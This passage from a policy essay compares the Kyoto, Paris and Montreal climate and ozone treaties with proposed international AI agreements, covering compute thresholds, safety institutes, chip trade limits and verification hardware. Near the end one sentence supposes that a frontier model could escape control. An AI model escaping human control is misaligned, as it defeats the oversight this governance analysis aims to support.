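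This does not prove that adding penalties to Paris would make it work. Governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already want to keep, in which case their compliance would be wrongly attributed to the penalties. A tougher treaty may also lose members. Trade agreements have an advantage because a country that breaks the rules can lose access to markets it values, while a country that leaves a climate treaty still benefits from other countries' cuts.

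A climate treaty with broad coverage and small cuts can reduce global emissions more than one with narrow coverage and deeper cuts. A treaty that covers 27 per cent of emissions and reduces them by 7 per cent lowers the global total by about 1.9 per cent. One that covers 90 per cent and reduces them by 3 per cent lowers it by 2.7 per cent. This is a fair argument for Paris over Kyoto, though it depends on the broader treaty reducing emissions at least somewhat.

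### A Paris Agreement for AI

Some writers look to Paris as a model for AI, as in the Harvard International Review's article on an AI Paris Agreement. If an AI agreement closely copied Paris, each government would write its own plan for testing and restricting frontier models, report on its progress and submit a stronger plan every few years.

The climate record suggests that many governments would join an AI agreement modeled closely on Paris, since they could decide for themselves how much to promise. It also suggests that many plans would be late, that most would describe what governments already intended to do, and that a change of leadership could undo them. Members could also leave with a year's notice, as they can under Paris.

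AI companies have already made similar promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below limits that each company set for itself in advance. There was no formal system of outside review, and several companies had published nothing by the February 2025 deadline. The promises still had some value, because outsiders could compare the published frameworks and criticise the weak ones.

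Governments would find AI pledges harder to compare than climate pledges, which they can at least convert into tonnes of emissions. There is no obvious way to weigh a promise to test models for dangerous biological knowledge against a promise to protect model parameters from theft. A compute cap would give countries a common unit, but developers can make models more capable without using more compute.

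A bigger problem is threshold harm, where a single developer outside an agreement can cancel its whole benefit. If two of three equally large emitters cut their emissions by 20 per cent and the third cuts nothing, they still achieve two thirds of the reduction they would if all three cut by 20 per cent. But if three AI developers could each build a dangerous capability in year 4, and only two pledge to wait until year 6, the third could still build it in year 4.

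The average delay is 16 months, but the third developer still builds the capability in year 4, so the chance of having adequate safeguards in time stays at 33 per cent in the earlier example. It would rise to 56 per cent if it depended on the average delay. Letting each participant choose its own limit is therefore much riskier for this kind of harm than for carbon dioxide.

The five-year cycle would also have to be much shorter. Governments that wrote AI pledges in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, would only now be due to renew them. Annual plans would be more realistic, but under Paris, many governments struggle to meet a deadline even once every five years.

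The best case for a Paris-style agreement is that it could prepare governments for a stronger one. They could use it to agree on what to report, train people to review the reports and learn which risks worry their rivals. Some governments that would refuse a binding limit today would join. But restraining frontier developers would require at least the countries that host them to accept common limits, because voluntary pledges from everyone else could not make up for a missing one from the United States or China.

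## The argument that early agreements shape what follows

Supporters of early agreements can accept that the first treaty will probably require little of its members, as the 1992 climate convention did, and still want governments to sign it because of what it makes possible later. A weak agreement could set up institutions that make the next one easier to reach. It could push investment towards safer technology, which then becomes cheaper. Or it could encourage a few countries to act first and so reduce the cost for the rest. The climate record offers some support for all three routes, but each has a step that could fail.

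### Institutions

Before governments can limit an activity, they have to agree how to measure it, who will check the figures and where to settle disputes. The 1992 convention settled much of this without limiting anyone's emissions. At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, its members began the process that led to the Kyoto Protocol, which they adopted two years later. In *After Paris*, an essay comparing AI summits with the climate conferences, Perlo (2025) points out that they did this years before a strong scientific consensus existed.

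Suppose a treaty would bring each government a benefit of 10 units, but complying would cost 8 and negotiating 3, so no government would pursue it. If an earlier agreement has already supplied the definitions, the experts and a place to meet, negotiating might cost only 1, and the treaty becomes worthwhile. But if complying costs 12, the treaty isn't worthwhile even if negotiating costs nothing. Institutions therefore help most with agreements that governments already almost want, and this limit is the weakest point in the argument that early agreements shape later ones.

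Institutions don't guarantee speed either. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) reports that 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26 per cent tariff cut. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties, despite four decades of experience. The added members and subjects slowed the talks more than experience sped them up.

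In *Catalytic cooperation*, the Oxford political scientist Thomas Hale (2018) explains that the early trade rounds helped in a different way, by allowing more companies to operate across borders. Those companies then pressed their governments for further cuts. An agreement can create organised interests that support it, much as fossil fuels did. Expert bodies have a mixed record. Hale describes the Montreal Protocol's technical committees as especially effective, but finds little sign that the climate convention's earlier review and technology bodies helped countries learn.

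### Cheaper technology

An agreement can shift investment before any limit applies, if companies think one is likely enough. Suppose a dirty plant would earn its owner 100 without an emissions limit and 40 with one, while a clean plant would earn 70 without a limit and 90 with one. The clean plant has the higher expected earnings once the chance of a limit exceeds 37.5 per cent. An early agreement that raises this chance from 20 to 50 per cent therefore changes the owner's decision without restricting anything. The argument is weakest in assuming that investors will believe the agreement, because the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol without ratifying it and later left the Paris Agreement twice.

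Once companies start building, experience reduces their costs. Under a pattern known as Wright's law, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. For solar panels the fall has been about 20 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%*. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the cost to about 11 per cent of the original (0.8¹⁰). Each doubling takes twice as many panels as the one before, at 80 per cent of the price, so it costs 1.6 times as much.

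| Doublings | Total output, compared with the start | Share of original cost left | Spending on the latest doubling (first = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 80% | 1 |
| 3 | 8 times | 51% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 32 times | 33% | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 11% | 69 |

The first five doublings cut the cost by two thirds but account for only about 9 per cent of the spending over all ten. A few early buyers can therefore lower the cost a great deal, which is a good reason to start while a technology is still expensive and not widely used.

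The cost of solar power has fallen even faster than this rule suggests. The average cost of electricity from new solar plants has fallen by 89 per cent since 2010, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA*, an account of a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency. Global solar capacity doubled about six times in that period, so the 20 per cent rule would predict a fall of about 74 per cent. But the rule describes panels, while the cost of electricity also depends on construction, interest rates and sunshine. In 2025 the world added more than 500 gigawatts of solar capacity, yet the average cost stayed at $44 per megawatt-hour. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* explains that more expensive finance and slightly lower output offset the savings on equipment.

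A learning curve also can't prove that buying more panels makes them cheaper, because people buy more when prices fall. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik tried to separate the causes by breaking the cost of a panel into parts and tracking how each one changed. MIT News reports that the most important change in the panels themselves was that they converted more sunlight into electricity. Government policies that expanded the market were also critical.

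### Redirecting research

In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) model an economy in which researchers choose whether to improve clean or dirty machines. Each discovery builds on earlier ones in the same field. If clean and dirty energy can easily replace each other, the more advanced field also has the larger market, so researchers looking for profit choose that field. The less advanced field's products sell at higher prices, which gives researchers some reason to work on them, but not enough to change the result. Dirty technology starts ahead, so without a policy it keeps improving while clean technology stands still. This process resembles Arthur's lock-in, except that the choices of researchers, rather than buyers, reinforce the lead.

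They assume that research raises productivity by 2 per cent a year in whichever field receives it. Suppose dirty technology is twice as productive as clean technology, and a government pays all the researchers to switch to clean technology. Clean technology then catches up after 35 years. If the government waits ten years first, dirty technology becomes about 2.4 times as productive as clean technology, and catching up takes 45 years from that point. Clean technology therefore catches up 55 years from now instead of 35, so each year of delay postpones catching up by two years.

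In one version of the full model, waiting ten years to act does as much harm as cutting consumption by 8.5 per cent in every period. That version assumes that clean and dirty energy are very close substitutes and that people value the future almost as much as the present. With weaker substitution and less concern for the future, the best policy is to wait about 50 years before moving research to clean technology. Early action is therefore best in the model under many assumptions, but not all.

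It also responds to the argument about leakage. According to an earlier version of the paper (2009), regulation in rich countries alone may be enough to avoid a global disaster if the two kinds of energy are close enough substitutes. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, producers elsewhere have their own reasons to use it. In the model, a partial agreement could therefore shape the outcome even if no more countries joined.

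A later review, *Green innovation and the transition toward a clean economy* (2023), provides some evidence for the underlying mechanism, reporting path dependence in companies' choices between green and dirty innovation. But critics of late agreements can accept this evidence, since it supports their premise that steering is easier early. Governments can also subsidise clean research at home, so the case for early action is not necessarily a case for an early treaty.

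### Who paid for cheap solar power

The fall in the cost of solar power was mostly due to national policy. Germany first required utilities to buy renewable electricity at a guaranteed price in 1991, a year before governments adopted the climate convention. In 2000, before the Kyoto Protocol took effect, it introduced much more generous payments for solar power. According to a commentary on Project Syndicate, German citizens paid for the critical stage of cost reduction by providing a large market.

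China then built the factories, and its share of world solar cell production rose from 14 per cent in 2006 to 60 per cent in 2013, helped by subsidies, according to the American think tank ITIF. Kyoto did not limit China's emissions, so an emissions target cannot explain this expansion. We also cannot neatly divide the credit between China and Germany, because Chinese manufacturers grew partly by selling to customers subsidised under German law.

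The timing makes it even harder to credit Paris. Hale reports that the cost of solar cells fell by 75 per cent between 2010 and 2015, and governments adopted Paris only in December 2015. Cheaper clean energy probably also made governments more willing to sign.

Kyoto may have contributed more. It gave Germany a legal target, and supporters of solar subsidies could present them as a way to meet it. The Project Syndicate commentary describes German policy as a mix of industrial strategy and acceptance of Europe's carbon goals. That makes some treaty influence plausible, but solar's success is much stronger evidence that early demand helps a technology succeed than that an early treaty can create that demand.

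### Cooperation that spreads

Economists usually treat climate change as a problem of free riding, in which each country enjoys the benefit of others' restraint without sharing its cost. Hale thinks this explains only part of what has happened, since many governments, cities and companies have acted without any promise that others would follow. In his account,

gain from acting = value of the shared benefit − cost of acting + private benefit of acting.

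The private benefits of climate action, such as cleaner air, new industries and votes, differ between countries, and for some they exceed the cost. As more countries act, the cost falls and the benefits rise, so acting may become worthwhile for others too. Hale calls this catalytic cooperation.

In a hypothetical example, five countries gain private benefits of 11, 9, 7, 5 and 3 units from acting. Acting costs 10 at first, and each country that acts lowers the cost for the rest by 2. The first country acts because 11 is more than 10. The cost falls to 8, so the second acts, and the process continues until all five have acted without any punishment under a treaty.

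If the second country's benefit were 7.5 instead of 9, the process would stop after the first country. A grant of just over 0.5 to the second would restart it and bring in the other three. Adding a sixth participant with a benefit of 8.5, perhaps a large city or an American state, would have the same effect. Hale therefore thinks more participants can help, although they usually make negotiations harder. An agreement in which countries choose their own pledges lets willing countries start, and regular rounds of pledges let the others raise theirs as costs fall.

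Wind power followed a similar path. California led the world in installing turbines in the 1980s, but bought many of them from Danish manufacturers, who then persuaded their own government to support wind. Germany followed in the 1990s, and later China and Texas installed more than the early leaders. Between 1970 and 2000, California, Denmark and Germany together spent about $3.6 billion on research and subsidies, while the cost of wind power fell by 85 per cent. Again, the first movers started before there was a climate treaty, and Denmark's support owed much to the oil crisis.

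The weakest step is the assumption that falling costs will eventually persuade everyone who matters. A government that depends on oil revenue may lose more as clean energy improves. Hale himself wrote in 2020 that the Paris Agreement lacks the tools to coerce such laggards. He suggests that enforcement could follow catalytic cooperation, with countries that have already changed course using carbon tariffs to penalise the others.

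### When the first design persists

An early agreement can have lasting effects even when it is poorly designed. The 1992 convention listed the countries classed as industrialised, and Kyoto set emission limits only for countries on that list. The list reflected conditions in the early 1990s. South Korea and Singapore grew rich without limits, and China, which also had none, became the largest emitter soon after Kyoto came into force.

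Perlo argues that China's exemption from Kyoto's limits provoked a backlash in the United States, where politicians feared that limits would put American companies at a disadvantage. The dispute continued after Kyoto's targets expired, and in 2023 the House of Representatives unanimously passed the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act". The Paris Agreement let each country choose its own limit, but governments did not adopt it until 18 years after Kyoto.

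Treating developing countries differently was only part of the problem with Kyoto. The Montreal Protocol also treated them differently by giving them extra time, but its schedule fixed when their limits would begin. Kyoto had no rule that would automatically impose limits on a country as it grew richer. Such a rule might have prevented much of the later dispute, though developing countries might have refused to join a treaty with one.

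Cheap solar power has a similar drawback. ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) argues that Chinese subsidies cut prices but undermined promising alternative solar technologies. The dominant design became so cheap that newer ones had trouble competing. Early support can therefore help an economy replace one technology but make it hard to move beyond the first acceptable replacement.

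Cihon and colleagues warn that a central AI institution could be slow to create, since the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Talks on new technologies are especially difficult when a few states have much more at stake than others, or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI.

Companies could also find a central body easier to influence, because they would need to target only one organisation, and a body built for one set of problems might fail to adapt to the next. A public failure might make governments lose confidence in better proposals, and a body that survived without achieving anything could still block them. Cihon and colleagues think an institution's design matters more than whether it is centralised, and suggest regular renegotiation, rules that expire and mandates that governments can expand in stages.

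An AI treaty could repeat Kyoto's mistake by setting a fixed limit. Most of the proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years, developers could stay below a threshold of 10²⁵ and still build a model that would once have needed up to eight times that amount. Several proposals therefore call for regular revisions, and one would have members meet at least once a year to review the limit.

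### What cheap solar would mean for AI

Frontier AI has no ready substitute, as coal has in solar power, but three kinds of technology could play part of that role.

Safety methods, such as better ways to monitor and control a model, would be the most valuable. Companies have a commercial reason to develop some of them, because customers want reliable products, but they have less reason to pay for protection against rare disasters that would mostly harm other people. Better safety methods may also increase the demand for frontier AI, because a safer model is easier to sell. In that respect they are more like filters on a coal plant's chimney, which make coal power more acceptable, than like solar panels, which can replace it.

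This difference limits how far we can apply the 2012 model of research to AI. Its most hopeful result is that a temporary subsidy is enough, but this holds only if clean technology can replace dirty technology. In the model, a temporary subsidy cannot prevent a disaster when the two complement each other. But the model doesn't include technology that makes dirty machines safe. A cheap and adequate safeguard for AI could shape the outcome even if companies kept building larger models, and developers outside an agreement could adopt it too.

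Evaluation is another candidate, because governments would find it easier to agree on limits if they could test models cheaply and trust the results. Scholefield and colleagues describe the field as immature, because small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's score and nobody can anticipate every dangerous capability. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A solar panel from 2010 still generates electricity, but a test written for an older model may be far too easy for a new one, so testers lose some of their accumulated progress.

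Hardware that supports verification, such as chips that can show how their owners have used them, would depend most on an agreement. Buyers gain little from such a feature and may not want it, so manufacturers have little reason to develop it unless they expect governments to require it. Similarly, few Germans would have bought early solar panels without the guaranteed price. An early agreement could create that expectation of a requirement years before any limit took effect. Because owners replace AI chips quickly, the feature could then spread to most chips in use within several years.

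### What the first AI agreements have started

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024. Parties to the convention must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. They must also address the risks from private companies, though they can choose how. They have to report on what they have done and meet as a conference. The 1992 climate convention created the same kind of structure.

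The Council of Europe's convention has little to do with the race to build more capable models, however. It does not require countries to cover activities that protect national security, and it exempts most research on systems that are not yet available for use. It does not limit training or require anyone to report compute. The United States took part in the negotiations, but China did not. The convention could make a later agreement on AI and human rights easier, but governments would have to develop most of what they need for a frontier AI treaty separately.

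The summits that Britain started in 2023 have done more of that work. They led to the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries. By then, according to Scholefield and colleagues, Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies. The report and the institutes are a start on the institutional route because they give governments a shared account of the risks and people who can test models.

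Unlike the climate conferences, the AI summits did not move towards binding limits. The United States and Britain declined to sign even the non-binding declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, and Perlo describes the discussion there as distinctly anti-regulation. He wanted governments to start drafting treaty text anyway, so they would have something ready if severe risks appeared. Such a draft would be useful preparation for the kind of emergency agreement Leicht expects.

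There is less evidence that agreements are shaping AI through technology. Record spending on chips and data centres suggests that investors do not expect a strict limit soon. Neither the convention nor the summits created a guaranteed market for safer designs or verifiable hardware.

Catalytic cooperation has started mainly in testing. When one institute publishes a good method, others can use it without paying to develop their own, so each new institute costs less to run well. Restraint does not spread this way, because a developer that delays a dangerous model does not make it easier for its competitors to delay, and may increase what they can gain by going ahead. Similarly, Hale excludes nuclear proliferation from his theory because the rewards for free riding are too high.

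## How the ozone treaty turned an established industry

Chemical companies had sold CFCs since the 1930s, and the world used about 1.1 million tonnes of them in 1986. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and by 2006 annual use had fallen to about 35,000 tonnes. The protocol is the strongest counterexample to the view that a late agreement can only reduce harm, provided that the treaty caused the fall and that the industry had real momentum before it.

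### How established the industry was

CFCs sold well because they were cheap, stable, nonflammable and barely toxic. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, sprays, foams and car air conditioners, and to clean circuit boards. Factories in the United States and Western Europe made roughly three quarters of the world's supply, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. According to the industry, American businesses that relied on CFCs produced goods and services worth $28 billion a year, and the equipment that used them was worth $135 billion, or about $390 billion in today's money. That is a little over half of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026.

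In the mid-1970s, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by damaging the ozone layer, then spent more than a decade disputing the evidence. Around 1980, producers and users formed a lobbying group to oppose further American rules, and DuPont largely stopped researching substitutes, which would have cost more than CFCs and had no market. In March 1988, six months after governments adopted the treaty, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts.

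CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so the company could afford to stop selling them. Much of the momentum behind CFCs came from its customers, who had designed their products and factories around the chemicals.

### How one step led to the next

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that sunlight in the upper atmosphere breaks CFCs apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, but many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most aerosols. This was fairly easy because manufacturers could switch to cheaper propellants such as butane. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world output was rising again.

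The aerosol ban also changed what American companies wanted. They had lost a market that their European competitors kept, and they feared that the US government would restrict more uses unilaterally. In 1986 their lobbying group accepted the idea of an international limit on growth, which would at least bind their competitors too.

European governments opposed strict limits during the talks on the Vienna Convention of 1985, but the negotiators agreed to hold scientific workshops and resume talks on a protocol. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. Governments already had a forum and a timetable for discussing the finding.

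When governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, they still did not know what had caused the ozone hole. Some scientists blamed winds or solar activity, and American research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would tie the hole to chlorine. The negotiators left the hole out of their calculations. The uncertainty helps explain why the first cuts were modest.

The 1987 text made it easy to strengthen the treaty later. Members had to review the science at least every four years, and they could tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone without a new round of ratification. Adding new chemicals still required an amendment that each country had to ratify.

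In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone had also thinned over North America and Europe. Within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Once it was investing in substitutes, it had a reason to want a complete ban, since cheap CFCs from other firms would undercut its new products. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000 and created a fund to help developing countries switch. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They also extended the treaty's controls to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), weaker ozone-destroying chemicals that companies were using as replacements.

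The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the same fund and reporting system to the next replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

A 1996 study in *Nature* by Harry Slaper and colleagues shows how much depended on the revisions. They modelled skin cancer in the United States and north-western Europe under three sets of rules.

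| Rules | CFC production in industrialised countries | Modelled rate of skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | Keeps growing | Up to four times as high by 2100, and still rising |
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the old level by the end of the 1990s | Up to twice as high by 2100, and still rising |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Ends by 1996 | Peaks almost 10% higher around 2060 |

The 1987 text was too weak on its own, because it would have slowed the damage to the ozone layer without stopping it. But the treaty led to later rules under which the damage peaks and then heals.

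### Results and the world without the treaty

Countries have phased out around 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). The atmosphere recovers much more slowly, because the main CFCs survive in it for 50 to 100 years. Above Antarctica, the amount of ozone-depleting substances has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The UN's 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due in full at the end of the year and may revise these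 dates.

The size of the ozone hole varies too much from year to year for a single year to show much about the trend. In 2025 it was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), and a year later it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes the increase to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which kept the air there cold. The 2026 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles, and a NASA scientist estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

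Several studies have modelled a world without the treaty. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) assumed that CFC production would have grown by 3 per cent a year, and found that two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. In *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (2007), Guus Velders and colleagues estimated that the protocol would avoid the equivalent of about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2010, five or six times the annual cut that Kyoto's first targets required. The original measures may avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, and the Kigali Amendment another 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100, according to an analysis reported by the environmental think tank IISD. Paul Young and colleagues (2021) estimated that the treaty would avoid a total of 2.5°C of warming by the end of the century, partly because strong ultraviolet light would have damaged plants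 that absorb carbon dioxide.

These counterfactuals probably overstate the treaty's effect. With growth of 3 per cent a year, CFC output in 2065 would have been about ten times its 1987 level, and governments would have been unlikely to allow this while the ozone layer vanished. A fairer comparison would include the bans that countries would have adopted without the treaty.

In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency projected ozone losses by 2050 of about 16 per cent with no controls, 10 per cent if the United States alone applied the protocol's limits, and 2 per cent if other countries applied them too. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997), however, found that countries' cuts up to 1989 matched what each would have chosen for its own benefit, and suggested that the protocol might have been largely symbolic. That is plausible for the first two years, but it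 is a much weaker explanation for the complete phase-out that followed, especially in developing countries whose demand for refrigerators was growing quickly.

### Why it worked

Accounts of the Montreal Protocol's success usually mention clear evidence of harm, the small number of producers, available substitutes, trade limits and money for poorer countries. The order of events helps show how much each factor mattered.

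Proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole helps explain DuPont's reversal and the London revision, but it came too late to explain the 1987 agreement. In 1987 it mattered more that the expected benefits of acting, even on uncertain evidence, far exceeded the costs. The Environmental Protection Agency valued the treaty's benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, and its costs at $21 billion. Acting alone would still have brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion for the same cost, so the United States had good reasons to lead whatever other countries did.

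The rules were practical because only a small number of companies made the chemicals, so governments could measure production at the factory instead of inspecting millions of refrigerators. Many of these companies could also make the substitutes, which meant they could keep their customers after losing a product.

The substitutes were less ready than people now tend to remember. In 1986 DuPont said it could have them in about five years if regulation created a market, and it still had to finish safety testing. Chemists knew from earlier research which molecules to try, but companies had little reason to pay for the work until governments acted. The treaty, which the substitutes had helped make possible, made them profitable. Where engineers have found no good replacement, members have made exceptions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) notes, for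 example, that airlines still use halon 1301, a powerful ozone-destroying gas, to fight fires on aircraft.

The trade limits discouraged free riding. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, then stop selling to them, and later stop importing products such as refrigerators that contained the chemicals. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that these limits made joining the better choice for a country once enough others had joined.

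A simple example shows how. Suppose trade in the affected goods is worth 10 units to a country, members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. Complying costs 4, and the country's own cuts are worth 1 to it in reduced ozone loss. If members account for a share *f* of its possible trade, then

gain from joining = (10*f* + 1 − 4) − 10(1 − *f*) = 20*f* − 13.

| Members' share of trade | Gain from joining, without trade limits | Gain from joining, with trade limits |
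|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3 | −13 |
| 50% | −3 | −3 |
| 70% | −3 | +1 |
| 100% | −3 | +7 |

Without trade limits, the country always does better outside the treaty. With them, it does better to join, but only once members account for more than 65 per cent of its trade. An early member could lose heavily if nobody followed. The real treaty reduced this risk by taking effect only after at least eleven countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

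Almost every country joined the treaty, so members hardly had to use the trade limits, and their effect is difficult to measure. Taiwan's behaviour suggests that the threat of them mattered. It could not join because most members did not recognise it as a state, but it complied with the treaty anyway to protect its exports. The threat was weaker against China and India, whose companies could sell to huge markets at home. Both governments held out for financial help and joined soon after the London meeting created the fund.

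Countries agreed on $695 million for that fund for 2027 to 2029, VietnamPlus reports. This is 28 per cent less than the record $965 million for the previous three years (KT Press, *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions*, 2026). The treaty's technical panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.28 to $1.75 billion (Refindustry, *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil’s HVACR sector*, 2026).

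The leading countries probably acted because the domestic benefits were large and substitutes seemed achievable, while most of the others followed because of trade limits and money from the treaty's fund. Without the fund, rich countries might well have phased out CFCs, but the treaty probably would not have become nearly universal.

### The illegal CFC-11 emissions

By 2010 the treaty required every member to have stopped producing CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Its concentration in the atmosphere should have fallen faster each year as the gas left in old foam and equipment ran down. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by half after 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, even though countries were reporting almost no production. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern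 hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a new source in the north.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternative, an HCFC whose supply the government was restricting. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. They could not locate the rest because few monitoring stations were close enough to other possible sources.

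China's government inspected factories, seized illegal chemicals and prosecuted some of the people involved. Two studies published in 2021 found that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level. The episode probably delayed the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly. But companies had broken the ban for about six years before anyone reported it, and scientists discovered the violations from measurements of the atmosphere rather than from official figures.

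That safeguard is weakening. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. KT Press describes a similar unexplained gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, and estimates based on atmospheric measurements.

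Legal emissions are also a problem, because the protocol does not limit ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape, but *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that the assumptions behind this exemption have failed. Use of these chemicals as raw material grew by 163 per cent from 2000 to 2024, and the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). In November 2025, members postponed a decision on these chemicals.

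### What AI has in common with CFCs

Frontier AI also comes from a small number of companies, and even fewer make the chips these companies need. But the AI developers have more to lose than DuPont did. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides access to their models, so a treaty that ended frontier development would threaten their whole business. Google and Meta are closer to DuPont's position because they have other large sources of income.

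The Montreal Protocol's rules for existing equipment are easier to copy. It limited new chemicals and let people keep their old refrigerators until they wore out, so few owners had a reason to oppose it. But the chemicals in old equipment can still leak. Vietnam alone had about 49,000 tonnes of HCFCs and HFCs in equipment in 2024, according to VietnamPlus. An AI agreement could similarly restrict new training and leave released models in use. Customers would keep what they had already paid for, but the agreement would not reduce any danger from those models.

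Some writers on AI policy want to copy the ozone treaty's trade limits, because the United States left the Paris Agreement with almost no penalty. A country that left an AI treaty, or never joined, might lose access to members' markets or face legal liability for harm its models caused. Restricting outsiders' access to chips would be a more direct threat, since chips are hard to replace.

A penalty for staying out of a treaty only works if joining would remove it. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. If those limits would continue after China signed a treaty, they would give it no reason to sign. Lifting them in return for China's signature would strengthen the United States' main rival, a risk that members of the Montreal Protocol did not face when they sold each other refrigerators. The threat of losing access to chips would probably work better on smaller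 countries that depend on American supply. For countries that fear safety rules would leave them behind, Grey and Segerie suggest economic arrangements like those in the Montreal Protocol.

The same writers also propose capability thresholds, under which a developer could not release a model that reached a set level in tests for dangerous abilities. They point out, correctly, that ozone scientists gave governments specific quantities to act on. But the protocol limited tonnes of chemicals, each weighted by its power to destroy ozone compared with CFC-11, and the limits did not depend on how much ozone had disappeared. HCFC-22, for example, has a weight of about 0.055, so 100 tonnes of it count as about 5.5.

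A compute cap would resemble Montreal's limits more closely than a capability threshold would, because compute is a measurable input. But nobody can rate one AI model as 0.055 times as dangerous as another, as the protocol does for chemicals that deplete ozone, and any fixed cap weakens as training methods improve. Montreal's regular scientific reviews and quick procedure for tightening limits may therefore be more useful precedents for AI than the limits themselves.

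The most serious objection is that frontier AI still has no safer substitute. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas was inside. The gas was also a small part of the price. If a $500 refrigerator contained $5 worth of refrigerant, a substitute costing three times as much would add only $10, or 2 per cent. Customers of frontier AI pay for its ability to do difficult work with little supervision, and that same ability could make a model dangerous.

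This objection is weaker for some uses. A specialised system can predict protein shapes without being able to run a cyberattack. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not pursue goals of its own. If it worked, it could replace some of what customers now get from AI agents. Companies have little reason to spend heavily on such a system while their competitors can sell agents without restriction, just as DuPont had little reason to develop substitutes in the early 1980s. But DuPont's chemists already knew which molecules to try, whereas nobody knows whether a safer design could match the best agents.

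Exceptions would also be riskier in an AI treaty than they were under the Montreal Protocol. Members let manufacturers keep using CFCs in asthma inhalers for more than a decade after the main ban, and the small amounts did little damage. An AI treaty could make a similar exception for medical research. But someone would have to build a frontier model before using it even for that one purpose, and once it existed, it could escape control or thieves could copy its parameters.

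## Whether compliance can be checked

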